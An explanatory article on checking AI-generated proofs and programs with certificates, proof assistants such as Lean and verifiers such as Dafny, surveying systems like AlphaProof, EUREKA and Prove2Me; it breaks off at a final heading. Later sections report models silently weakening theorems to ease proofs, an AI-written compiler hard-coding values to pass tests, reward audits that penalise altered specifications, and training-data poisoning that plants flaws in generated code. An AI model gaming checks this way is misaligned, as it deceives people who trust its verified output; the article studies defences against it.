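# Verifying AI-Generated Proofs and Programs by Checking the Output

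## What it means to check an answer without trusting its source

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. When such an answer comes with the right supporting data, a short program can confirm it, and the recipient does not need to trust, or even know, its source. Programmers have used this idea for decades to guard against bugs in their own software. Mathematicians use it to check proofs too long for anyone to read, with programs called proof assistants. It now matters for AI because AI systems find proofs and write programs by searches that nobody can follow.

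The number 2^67 − 1, or 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, is a small example. In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne implied that it was prime, meaning that only 1 and the number itself divide it. In the nineteenth century Édouard Lucas announced that his calculations indicated that neither 2^67 − 1 nor 2^89 − 1 was prime. His method could show that a number had factors without finding them, so a reader had to repeat the calculation or take his word for it. Lucas was right about 2^67 − 1 but wrong about 2^89 − 1, which is one of the primes that Mersenne's list missed, as Leo Corry recounts in *Hunting Prime Numbers*.

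The American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, settled the first case. He sifted the candidate factors up to sixteen million and found nothing. Then he looked for a way to write the number as a difference of two squares, using what he knew of its remainders to rule out nearly every candidate, and arrived at

2^67 − 1 = 381,015,982,504² − 380,822,274,783² = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

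According to a popular story, Cole spent "three years of Sundays" finding the factors, then worked out both sides on a blackboard without saying a word. Corry points out that the writer Eric Temple Bell is the only source for the three years, and that the printed record mentions no silent performance. The search was long in any case, though a computer now does it in a few seconds, according to the University of St Andrews' biography *Frank Nelson Cole*. Checking the factors takes one multiplication. A reader who has never heard of quadratic remainders, or who thinks Cole guessed, can do it with a pencil and be as sure of the result as Cole was.

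### Certificates and checkers

Cole's two factors are a *certificate*, data delivered with an answer that lets someone else confirm the answer without repeating or trusting the search for it. The *checker* is the program or person that reads the certificate and accepts or rejects it. For a claim that a number N is composite, the checker must multiply the two factors, compare the result with N, and confirm that both factors are larger than 1. Without the last step, it would accept 1 × N as evidence that N is composite, even when N is prime.

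A checker has the property of *soundness* if it never accepts a proof of a false statement. Many useful checks are not sound. Casting out nines, an old way to check a multiplication, uses the sum of each number's digits to compare remainders on division by 9. It catches many errors, but not all. Cole's factors each leave remainder 1, and so does their product, 2^67 − 1, but the remainders would still agree if Cole had swapped two digits in one of the factors. Soundness only limits what a checker accepts, so a sound checker may still reject a true claim if the certificate for it is bad.

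*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) argues that all complicated software should return evidence that its answers are correct. An ordinary program takes an input x and returns only an output y, so the user has to hope that y is right. A certifying program also returns a certificate w, and a separate checker uses w to check that y is correct for x. The paper's first example is deciding whether the points in a network can be coloured red and blue so that every line joins a red point to a blue one. If they can, the colouring is the certificate. If they can't, the certificate is a closed loop with an odd number of lines. The colours have to alternate around the loop, so after an odd number of steps the starting point would need both colours.

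The user needs to understand why an odd loop rules out a colouring, but not the converse theorem, that every network without a colouring contains an odd loop, which matters only to whoever writes the program. If a bug makes the answer or certificate wrong, the checker rejects the output, but the user can't tell from this whether the answer was wrong or only the certificate. McConnell and colleagues count more than a hundred problems with certifying algorithms. Two of those colleagues, Mehlhorn and Näher, came to the idea after a bug turned up in their software library, in a routine that tests whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines.

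Computer scientists usually study the gap between finding and checking an answer through a problem called 3-SAT. It asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula meets all of the formula's conditions, each of the form "a or b or not c". Anyone can confirm that a given choice works by reading through the formula once. Finding such a choice can be much harder, because n variables allow 2^n choices. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some fixed c > 0. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow's post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the new algorithm's running time, which has an exponent of order n log log n / √(log n). This exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, but the running time is still far above a polynomial such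 as n², the usual standard for an efficient algorithm.

Nobody has proved that finding an answer must be harder than checking it. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, and it was still open in November, when Fortnow wrote *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) on Computational Complexity. If the answer were yes, a computer could in theory efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long. The claim that checking is easier than finding is therefore based on long experience with particular problems.

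Some true claims have no known short certificate. If a 3-SAT formula can be satisfied, a satisfying choice of values is a compact certificate, but nobody knows a certificate of unsatisfiability that stays short for every unsatisfiable formula. Solvers can log their reasoning for another program to check, but the logs can become enormous. McConnell and colleagues show that any deterministic program can be turned into a certifying one, in a weak sense, with little loss of speed. Their construction needs a formal proof that the program is correct, though, and they call it artificial. Still, it suggests that a proof can itself serve as a very general certificate.

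### How a proof assistant works

A proof in a journal is written for other mathematicians and leaves out steps they can fill in, while a formal proof includes every step. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) gives the definition that David Hilbert put forward about a century ago. A proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom, which the system takes as given, or a statement B that a rule allows one to write down because A and "if A then B" both appear earlier in the list. The last statement is the theorem.

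Suppose the axioms are "it is raining", "if it is raining, the pitch is wet" and "if the pitch is wet, the match is off". Then this is a formal proof that the match is off:

1. It is raining. (axiom)
2. If it is raining, the pitch is wet. (axiom)
3. The pitch is wet. (from 1 and 2)
4. If the pitch is wet, the match is off. (axiom)
5. The match is off. (from 3 and 4)

A program can check the list by comparing strings of letters, without any information about what rain is or why somebody thought of line 2.

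Real proofs in this style have so many steps that people use software to check them. A *proof assistant* is a program in which people or AI systems write statements and proofs in a form that a computer can check step by step. Rocq (until recently called Coq) and Isabelle are two examples, but mathematicians mostly use Lean, which Leo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Lean's shared library, Mathlib, has nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines. Any of those theorems can serve as a step in a new proof. Before AI took over much of the writing, formal proofs took a lot of labour. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years.

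Here is Cole's equation as a Lean theorem.

```
theorem cole :
    2 ^ 67 - 1 = 193707721 * 761838257287 := by
  decide
```

The first line names the theorem. The second, up to the sign `:=`, is the *formal statement*, the theorem as written in Lean's language. The word `by` marks the start of the proof, and `decide` is a *tactic*, a small program that tries to build a proof. This tactic looks for a procedure that can determine by calculation whether the statement is true, runs it, and turns a positive result into a *proof term*, a complete record of the reasoning in Lean's basic logic. The *kernel*, the small part of the proof assistant that does the final checking, then tests whether the proof term proves the statement. Changing a digit in either factor makes Lean reject the theorem.

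Lean's logic is a form of type theory, so checking a proof in Lean resembles the type checking a compiler does. A compiler rejects a program that passes text to a function that takes a number, because text is the wrong type. In Lean, every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. Checking the proof means checking that the object has that type.

A statement is separate from its proof, so Lean accepts a false statement as long as nobody offers a proof of it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, a^n + b^n differs from c^n. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and the two sides are equal when a, b and c are all 0, so the statement is false. It still compiles, and Lean would reject only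 an attempted proof of it.

### Gaps and added axioms

People rarely write a long proof from top to bottom, so Lean has a placeholder for the parts still missing.

```
theorem one_is_two :
    1 = 2 := by
  sorry
```

Lean accepts a proof that contains `sorry`, but gives a warning. `sorry` uses a special axiom, `sorryAx`, which can prove anything, according to Lean's manual. The danger is in larger projects, where a theorem may depend on an earlier result that contains a `sorry`. The editor still shows a pair of blue ticks next to the theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof.

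Users can also add their own axioms, which is useful for exploring what would follow from an unproved conjecture. But false axioms "undermine the very foundations of proofs", according to the Lean Language Reference's *Axioms*. Someone who declares `1 = 2` as an axiom can then derive every statement in the language, and the kernel will accept each derivation because it does follow from the axioms.

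Lean addresses both problems by tracking which axioms each proof depends on. The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists them. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* tells users to expect at most three. One lets Lean treat logically equivalent statements as equal, another lets it choose an element from any non-empty collection, and the third concerns the standard construction that treats related objects as identical. If `sorryAx` is on the list, part of the proof is missing. If any other axiom appears, the proof establishes the theorem only if that axiom holds.

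### Why the kernel is small

The software around a kernel is large and can have bugs. It includes the editor, the tactics, the search procedures and, increasingly, AI models that write whole files of proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a handbook, describes the kernel, by contrast, as a program with "the minimum amount of machinery" for building expressions in Lean's logic and checking them. Lean's manual explains that every tactic must produce a proof term for the kernel to check, so a faulty tactic can fail to prove something but cannot make Lean as a whole unsound.

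The idea is about as old as proof assistants. The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn built one of the first, Automath, in the late 1960s. The *de Bruijn criterion*, named after him, requires a proof assistant to produce complete proofs that a small, independent program can check. That program should be simple enough for a sceptic to write their own.

In the 1970s Robin Milner provided the same protection in another way, in a system called LCF. Milner's programming language, ML, sorts data into types, one of which in LCF is "theorem". Only a handful of functions, known as the kernel, can create a value of that type, one for each axiom or rule of the logic. Users may write any program on top of these functions, but ML's type checker prevents it from making a theorem in any other way. An *LCF design* does not have to store the proof, because the kernel checks each step as it happens. A system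 that meets de Bruijn's criterion keeps the proof, which takes memory but lets other people recheck it later with other software. Isabelle descends from LCF, while Lean and Rocq produce proof terms.

Lean users have written alternative kernels to recheck proofs. Carneiro (2024) wrote the first complete alternative to Lean's original kernel. It could verify all of Mathlib, though it ran 20 to 50 per cent slower than the original. Others have followed in different programming languages. Lean's developers note that when two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one of them has a bug. In August 2026, they published a post-mortem of a kernel bug.

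The largest test so far came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed. The proof, which Alpöge found with the company's AI model, Claude, was 17 million lines of Lean. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) logged the checks as they finished. The main theorems used only the three standard axioms. Two independently written kernels accepted the whole proof on the day of its release, one of them in less than 28 minutes. By the next day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two separate tools had also confirmed that the final theorem was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, a formulation that experts had already vetted. Nobody could have read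 17 million lines in that time, so confidence in the proof came from checking programs a tiny fraction of that size and from the experts who had vetted the short statement of the theorem.

### From theorems to programs

A program is a mathematical object too, and one can prove theorems about it. To do so one first needs a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do. Sorting is the standard example. A sorting program takes a list of numbers and returns a list, and its full specification has two parts:

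- The output is ordered: no entry is larger than the one after it.
- The output is a permutation of the input: every value occurs in it exactly as often as in the input.

Both parts are necessary. A program that always returns an empty list meets the first, and one that hands back its input untouched meets the second. For less familiar programs it is much easier to leave out such a condition without noticing. In Lean the whole specification of a program called `sort` fits on two lines:

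```
theorem sort_correct (xs : List Nat) :
    (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sort xs).Perm xs
```

The part in the first brackets means "for every list `xs` of natural numbers". The sign `∧` means "and", with the ordering condition on its left and the permutation condition on its right. A proof would follow `:=`.

A certificate can show either that one run of a program was correct or that the program is correct for all inputs. In the first case, a sorting program given 30, 10, 20 could return 10, 20, 30 along with the certificate 2, 3, 1, which records where in the input each entry came from. The checker confirms that the certificate lists every position exactly once, that each output entry matches the input entry at the listed position, and that the output is in order. It repeats this for every list the program sorts, so the user learns of an error on the run where it occurs. In the second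 case, someone proves once, before the program is run, that it meets its specification for all inputs. Proof-carrying code, in which a program travels with a proof for the recipient to check, takes this second approach.

Most programmers test their programs, but testing covers only the inputs somebody tries. A list of ten 64-bit numbers can take 2^640 different values, a number with 193 digits. McConnell and colleagues mention the bug in Intel's Pentium processor as one that such testing missed.

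A finite proof can cover infinitely many lists, usually by induction. Take insertion sort, which sets the first entry aside, sorts the rest, and then inserts the first entry where it belongs. An empty list is already in order. Suppose the program sorts every list of length n correctly. Given a list of length n + 1, it sets the first entry aside and sorts the other n, which by assumption come back in order with their values intact. It then inserts the first entry after every smaller value and before all the others, so the list stays ordered and no value is lost or duplicated. The program is therefore correct for length n + 1, and by induction for every length. A kernel can check this argument in an instant, and a test suite could not replace it because it can try only finitely many lists.

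Lean's home page shows a similar theorem about binary search, a method that looks for a value in a list by repeatedly halving the range where it could be. Programmers often get the ends of the range wrong by one. The theorem rules out such mistakes by guaranteeing that if the search reports a value missing, the value is not in the list, provided the list is sorted. The same program may miss a value that is in an unsorted list, without contradicting anything the kernel has checked.

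### The trusted base

That premise is part of what verification engineers call the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be right for a checked proof to mean what it seems to mean. For Cole's factors, the trusted base is tiny, consisting only of the rules of multiplication and the care of whoever carries them out.

Accepting a theorem in Lean requires trusting more. In the strictest procedure in the Lean Language Reference, the user writes the statement in a separate file and a tool rebuilds and rechecks the proof in isolation. Even then, the user relies on Lean's logic, the kernel that implements it, the tool, the isolation, and having written the right statement. Lean can also speed up a heavy calculation by compiling it and running it directly, but the result then also depends on the entire compiler. `#print axioms` lists this dependence as `Lean.trustCompiler`, and external checkers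 cannot recheck such a proof.

Programs require still more trust, because a proof about a program's text applies to the running program only if the compiler translates the text faithfully and the operating system and processor behave as the proof assumes. McConnell and colleagues observe that, strictly speaking, one would have to verify all of these too. They prefer to verify the checker, which is usually much simpler than the program it checks. Engineers can also choose which parts to rely on. SampCert, a library for publishing statistics without exposing individuals, comes with more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof and runs inside an Amazon cloud service. The deployed version uses a purpose-built translator instead of Lean's compiler, so the translator replaces the compiler in the trusted base.

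The assumptions about the world outside the computer are harder to list. In *Automation and Validation*, John D. Cook, a consultant who worked on Amazon's drone programme, describes collision-avoidance software that came with a formal proof. The proof covered two objects flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude, and Cook remarks that the software would be unnecessary if aircraft flew that way.

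## How AI systems find proofs and programs that a checker accepts

A checker's result doesn't depend on who wrote the certificate, so an AI system can guess freely and let the checker reject the bad guesses. Most systems that write formal proofs or verified programs work in a loop. A model proposes all or part of a proof, the checker accepts it or reports what went wrong, and the model uses any error report in its next proposal. Developers can also use the checker's results to train the model to make better proposals on later problems.

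EUREKA, a public proving service that runs on a Texas supercomputer, uses a simple version of this loop. A user submits a Lean file with `sorry` wherever a proof is missing. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general language model that anyone can download, searches the library, tries a step in Lean, reads the error or remaining goals, and tries again. Once it submits a finished file, a separate tool rechecks the proof against the original statement. In *EUREKA*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested the service on eight sets of problems with 2,012 entries. It proved 83.4 per cent on the first run and 94.2 per cent after restarts from saved work. When one agent worked alone, the model's writing and reasoning took 86 per cent of the time and Lean's checks took 9 per cent.

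### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used the checker's feedback for training as well as for search. The company announced AlphaProof's results in July 2024 and published the method in *Nature* in November 2025.

AlphaProof needed far more practice problems than people had written in Lean, so DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. The model turned about a million problems (Google DeepMind, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024) into 80 million formal statements (Nature Asia, 2025). A wrong translation does little harm during training, because AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, and so even a false one can be useful practice.

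To prove a statement, AlphaProof proposes tactics one at a time. Suppose the goal is to show that n² + n is even for every natural number n. The induction tactic replaces this goal with two, that 0² + 0 is even and that (n + 1)² + (n + 1) is even whenever n² + n is. Another tactic might treat even and odd n separately, and a third might make no progress. Lean carries out each tactic and returns the goals that remain. The choices form a tree, in which each node is an unfinished proof and each branch is a tactic.

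The tree is much too large to explore in full. AlphaProof searches it using the method of AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go through self-play. A neural network suggests moves and estimates how promising each position is, and the search concentrates on the promising ones. A chess player needs only one good move, but a proof by induction needs both of its parts. According to *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a blog post by team member Julian Schrittwieser, when a tactic splits a goal, the search therefore scores the goal by the hardest of the resulting parts.

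AlphaProof was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its own attempts. Whenever it found a proof that Lean accepted, that proof was used to train the network further, so it could then solve harder problems. AlphaProof worked through millions of problems this way in the weeks before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. During the contest, it also trained on variations of the contest problems that it generated itself, until it found a full solution.

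People translated the six Olympiad problems into formal language by hand. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest in the contest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. This matched a silver medallist's score, but the systems took up to three days on some problems, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

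Other systems have since overtaken AlphaProof. Ganguly and colleagues list three that solved all six problems of the 2026 Olympiad. EUREKA solved five at an average cost of $2.56 per problem. EUREKA also proved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a set drawn from an American university competition, for about 17 cents each, including failed attempts.

Much of AlphaProof's special machinery also turned out to be unnecessary. Its successor, AlphaProof Nexus, works on whole Lean files. *h1* (2026) describes how marked regions show where the agent may write proof code and where it may fill in a value, such as whether a conjecture is true or false. The agent resolved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Ganguly and colleagues note that a basic loop between a model and Lean solved the same nine, though it cost more on the hardest ones.

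### Formalising Fermat's Last Theorem

The proof of a deep theorem is too long for one agent's working memory, which can hold a proof of a few hundred lines. In 1995 Andrew Wiles published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is a whole number greater than 2. A project led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London has been formalising the theorem in Lean since 2024, with funding for five years. In August 2026 dozens of agents running Anthropic's Claude finished a complete Lean proof in 11 days. They formalised a known proof, a simplified version of Wiles's argument, but had to supply every step and whole areas of theory that Mathlib lacked.

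The first attempts failed. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the agents made some early progress but "quickly lost track of the project's state". They also duplicated one another's work, according to *Prove2Me* (2026) by DAPLab, the Columbia University group whose platform the agents used next. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prove2Me* that it is hard for many agents to share a set of Lean files because a change to one lemma forces Lean to recompile everything that depends on it, and agents that edit the same files get in each other's way.

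The Prove2Me platform stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof, and nobody can edit a statement once it is posted. A proof may rely on other statements on the platform, even unproved ones, in which case it shows that the theorem holds if those statements do. Each unproved statement is a task that any agent can take on without compiling the rest of the project. The statements and the links between them form a graph, which the agents used to decide what to do next. When an agent proves the last missing lemma, the platform marks every result that depended on it as proved. On the eleventh day, the platform marked the final theorem as proved within seconds of the last lemma.

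Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives a timeline of the run. People wrote no mathematics and no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem, though they sometimes suggested priorities. The agents were poor at predicting their own speed. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks to finish proving a theorem of Barry Mazur's, and that evening they finished the case they needed.

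The agents also checked one another's statements before trying to prove them, because an agent could otherwise spend days on a false one. On the last morning, one agent approved a false lemma after arguing that it was true, and another found a counterexample by computing a case. This review saves effort, but the soundness of the result does not depend on it. A false lemma that passes review still cannot be proved, so no proof that relies on it can be finished.

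The final graph had 29,511 theorems, and the proof ran to about 13 million lines of Lean, including about 2.5 million lines of generated boilerplate. Prove2Me had checked each proof separately, assuming the statements it relied on, so the team still had to check that the parts fitted together. They recompiled every theorem outside the platform and then built the whole graph as one Lean project, which would have exposed any circular reasoning. The result used only Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written kernel also accepted it. Working in isolation led to repetition, with about two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeating a statement from another file word for word.

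Anthropic credits the switch to Prove2Me for the success after the failed attempts. Chen and colleagues are more cautious about the smaller projects on their platform. One of these produced 151,000 lines with six agents on two consumer subscriptions, while an earlier project elsewhere had used 30,000 agents to produce 130,000 lines. The later project had both better models and better organisation, so it is impossible to tell from these figures how much each contributed.

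### Learning from counterexamples

Agents on Prove2Me can also submit disproofs. In one project, an agent built on a lemma that another agent then disproved. The first agent saw from the disproof that the lemma lacked a condition for a boundary case. It added the condition, and the corrected lemma completed that branch of the proof.

Computer scientists had automated this kind of correction long before language models. *Program synthesis* is the automatic construction of a program that meets a given specification, and one of its standard methods is *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*. The method was first used to complete "sketches", programs with parts left blank, as *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) recounts. It has two components, a synthesiser and a verifier, and *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) sets out how they take turns:

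1. The synthesiser finds a program that meets the specification on a short list of inputs.
2. The verifier looks for any input at all on which the program breaks the specification.
3. If there is no such input, the program is correct and the loop ends.
4. Otherwise the verifier adds the input it found to the list, and the loop returns to step 1.

For example, a synthesiser might search for a function f that returns the larger of two whole numbers x and y. The specification requires f(x, y) to be at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them. The synthesiser builds programs from x, y, addition, and choices of the form "if a ≤ b then c else d", trying shorter programs first. Its list of inputs starts empty, so any program is acceptable as the first proposal.

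| Round | Inputs on the list | Proposed program | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | x | x = 0, y = 1: returns 0, which is less than y |
| 2 | (0, 1) | y | x = 1, y = 0: returns 0, which is less than x |
| 3 | (0, 1), (1, 0) | x + y | x = 1, y = 1: returns 2, which is neither x nor y |
| 4 | (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) | if x ≤ y then y else x | none |

In the fourth round, the program has to return 1 on all three inputs. No sum of x's and y's does this, so the synthesiser tries conditionals. The verifier then has to rule out every pair of numbers as a counterexample. If x ≤ y, the program returns y, and if x > y, it returns x. The result meets all three conditions in both cases. Three examples were enough to find the program, but only this last check shows that it is correct for the infinitely many other inputs.

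The verifier is usually an *SMT solver*, a program that looks for values that satisfy a formula about numbers, arrays and similar objects, or shows that no such values exist. In step 2 it searches for values that make the specification false.

If there are finitely many candidate programs and one is correct, the loop must find a correct one, because each counterexample eliminates at least the program just proposed. With infinitely many candidates, it may run forever, as *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014) points out. The paper also shows that having the verifier always return the smallest counterexample does not let the loop solve any problems it couldn't otherwise solve. The example above has infinitely many candidates, but the loop still ends because the synthesiser tries short programs first and a short one is correct.

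### Searching for a high score

Some versions of this loop use a verifier, such as a set of tests, that can find mistakes but cannot prove that there are none. The loop then ends when the verifier finds no more mistakes, though the program may still be wrong. AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, searches in a related way. A language model changes a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes.

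How much a score establishes depends on what the evaluator measures. If the program schedules jobs on computers and the evaluator times it on last month's jobs, a high score is evidence only about similar jobs. If the program produces a mathematical object, an exact evaluator can work as a checker. Suppose the task is to place as many equal balls as possible so that they all touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. Anyone can verify an arrangement by computing distances, so an arrangement of 12 balls is a certificate that 12 fit. But showing that 13 do not fit requires a proof, which no score can provide. The two kinds of search can also work together. In his 2026 essay *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Lean's founder Leo de Moura mentions a case in which AlphaEvolve found a new mathematical construction and AlphaProof wrote the Lean proof about it.

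### Loops and invariants

The function for the larger of two numbers had only two cases to check. A program with a loop can go round any number of times, so a verifier cannot go through the cases one by one. It needs a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the first round and stays true after every round. Here is a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to n, written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

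```
method Sum(n: nat) returns (s: nat)
  ensures 2 * s == n * (n + 1)
{
  s := 0;
  var i: nat := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant i <= n
    invariant 2 * s == i * (i + 1)
  {
    i := i + 1;
    s := s + i;
  }
}
```

The line that starts with `ensures` is the specification. The two invariants tell the verifier how far the work has got: after i rounds, s is the sum of the numbers up to i. From the program and these annotations Dafny derives *verification conditions*, the formulas that must be true for the program to meet its specification. Here they amount to four claims:

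- At the start, i and s are 0, so i ≤ n and 2 × 0 = 0 × 1.
- If 2s = i(i + 1) and i < n before a round, then i + 1 ≤ n and 2(s + i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2) after it.
- When the loop stops, i is no longer less than n. Since i ≤ n, the two are equal, and the second invariant becomes the specification.
- The loop does stop, because n − i falls by 1 in each round and cannot go below 0.

The first two claims together form a proof by induction, like the one for insertion sort. Dafny and Verus, a similar tool for Rust programs, both pass the conditions to an SMT solver. The solver is a large program, so it adds more to the trusted base than a small kernel does.

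Finding the invariants is usually the hard part. "True" is an invariant of every loop, but nothing useful follows from it. Without the first invariant above, the verifier could prove only that i is at least n when the loop stops, and would reject a correct program. *Diversifying to Verify* (Yu and Martins, 2026) points out that verification can fail because the program is wrong, an invariant is too weak, or the solver is missing a helpful fact.

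Yu and Martins had a language model write four versions of a program for each of 73 tasks, one for each combination of loops or recursion with arrays or lists. They fixed the specification before the model wrote any code, so that it could not weaken the specification to make a proof easier. Of the 292 versions, 96 initially passed the verifier, and the total rose to 154 after two rounds of repairs based on its error reports. Using all four styles helped a little, with at least one version passing for 49 tasks, compared with 44 for the most successful style alone.

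### Turning existing software into verified software

Agents have also used this loop on software that people already rely on. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude convert zlib, a widely used compression library written in C. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura describes four steps:

1. Claude wrote a readable version of zlib's compression format in Lean.
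2. It ran the library's existing tests on the Lean version, which passed.
3. It stated the key properties as theorems and proved them.
4. It began work on a faster version, with a proof that this version always gives the same results as the readable one.

The fourth step was still in progress when de Moura wrote. The main theorem from the third step is that decompressing compressed data returns the original, at every compression level, for any input smaller than a gigabyte. It doesn't guarantee that compression makes the data smaller. The size limit comes from how Claude built the proof, and de Moura expects a human engineer would have removed it. No theorem connects the Lean version to the original C code, so the evidence that the two behave alike comes from the tests.

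Claude is a general-purpose model without special training for proofs, and it had little human guidance. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a compiler researcher similarly describes using Claude with Rocq to adapt an existing proof technique to another stage of a compiler. In about four days of writing, compiling and repairing, Claude produced a 7,800-line proof. A comparable proof had taken the researcher several months by hand. The researcher wrote no proof code but sometimes had to explain the reasoning when Claude got stuck. The researcher also warns that models sometimes weaken a theorem without saying so, to make it easier to prove.

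### Training on the verifier's feedback

This habit becomes a bigger problem when the verifier's result is also the training reward, because the model then learns whatever gets programs accepted. A verifier also only accepts or rejects, so if every attempt at a hard task fails, all the attempts earn the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a reward that addresses both problems.

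It gives partial credit for partial proofs. Ma and colleagues sort verification conditions into five categories: what must hold when a function ends, what must hold when another function calls it, safety (such as staying within an array), loop invariants, and termination. For each category c they count the conditions a task requires, N_c, before the model starts, so that the model cannot gain by setting itself easier ones. If e_c of these fail, the category scores r_c = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c. The overall ratio is a weighted average:

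Ω = Σ w_c r_c / Σ w_c

When the model has to write a whole program, conditions on the result have weight 1 and safety conditions have weight 0.5. Suppose a task has two conditions on the result and four safety conditions, and an attempt fails one of each. Then Ω = (1 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 3/4) / 1.5, or about 0.58.

An audit then looks for cheating. It compares the submitted specification with the original and searches for commands that tell the verifier to assume something without proof. Bonuses and penalties put the possible outcomes in a fixed order:

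| Attempt | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Program that passes only because the specification changed | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Proof that assumes what it should establish | −2 or less |

In training, the model makes several attempts at the same task, up to 20 turns each, and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. A second model, trained earlier only to write invariants and other annotations, tries to complete the proof whenever the first submits a program. The first model receives the higher of the two scores.

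After training with a reward that gave partial credit, a 35-billion-parameter model solved 93.5 per cent of new Dafny tasks with a verified program, up from 66.1 per cent. The same set-up with a pass-or-fail reward reached only 71.0 per cent, and training the model to imitate finished proofs lowered its score to 53.2 per cent. Partial credit mattered much less when the model received a correct program and had to write only the annotations. It then reached 76.7 per cent, against 75.2 per cent with the pass-or-fail reward. Ma and colleagues chose the best version of each model using the same tasks on which they report results. This inflates the scores of all the trained models, but it affects the rival rewards in the same way.

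Some of the skill carried over to a language and verifier not used in the model's training. Its success rate on a set of Verus tasks rose from 17.2 to 36.6 per cent. Models can also get such results without special training. EUREKA's model had none, and it wrote and proved all 77 programs in the AlgoVeri benchmark, where earlier general models and provers had succeeded on at most 23.4 per cent.

Ma and colleagues also tried their method on reported faults in real Python projects. The model had to write a patch and a separate program that captured the patch's intended behaviour in a form a verifier could check. After training, 88.1 per cent of the separate programs passed the verifier, but only 72.5 per cent of the patches passed the projects' own tests, up from 59.6 per cent before training. The verifier did not check the patches, so a patch could fail even when its accompanying program passed.

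## The case for judging the output and not the search

Many people who build and use proof assistants think one can accept the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without retracing what dozens of agents did over those 11 days. A claim that passes the check is true if the checker is sound, the formal statement means what people take it to mean, and the assumptions behind it are true. If those conditions hold, the claim is true even if its producer was careless, opaque or dishonest.

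In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because the checker makes their hallucinations harmless. He looks forward to programmers no longer reading AI-written code, just as they no longer read the machine code a compiler produces. But programmers trust compilers largely because of their long record. For AI-written code, a proof delivered with each program would have to replace that record.

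In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Leo de Moura also considers dishonest producers, describing an attacker who poisons a model's training data to plant subtle flaws in all the software it writes. Reviewers may miss such flaws, and an attacker who has studied the tests can design flaws that pass them. A formal specification is a better defence because it defines "correct" independently of the model. De Moura's example is a cryptographic library whose running time depends slightly on the secret key, which lets an eavesdropper work out the key. The library passes every test, but no valid proof can show that its running time is independent of the key.

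This works only if the specification includes the timing requirement. The theorem about the Lean version of zlib, for example, does not cover time. If the statement to be proved is fixed, De Moura is right that "a proof cannot be gamed", but a producer that can change the statement can still cheat. De Moura contrasts proofs with a C compiler written by AI agents, which hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite. De Moura also wants the checker to be open source and independent of the company that supplies the AI, since a company that supplied both would have a conflict of interest.

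Judging the output leaves people with less to do. In Miranda's *Asking the Right Question* (2026), the verifier checks the answer and a human checks the question. The human has to understand the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, but not the proof. A model's reasoning is getting harder to read, and with this approach being able to read it also matters less. Miranda warns, however, that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof.

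### Code that carries its own proof

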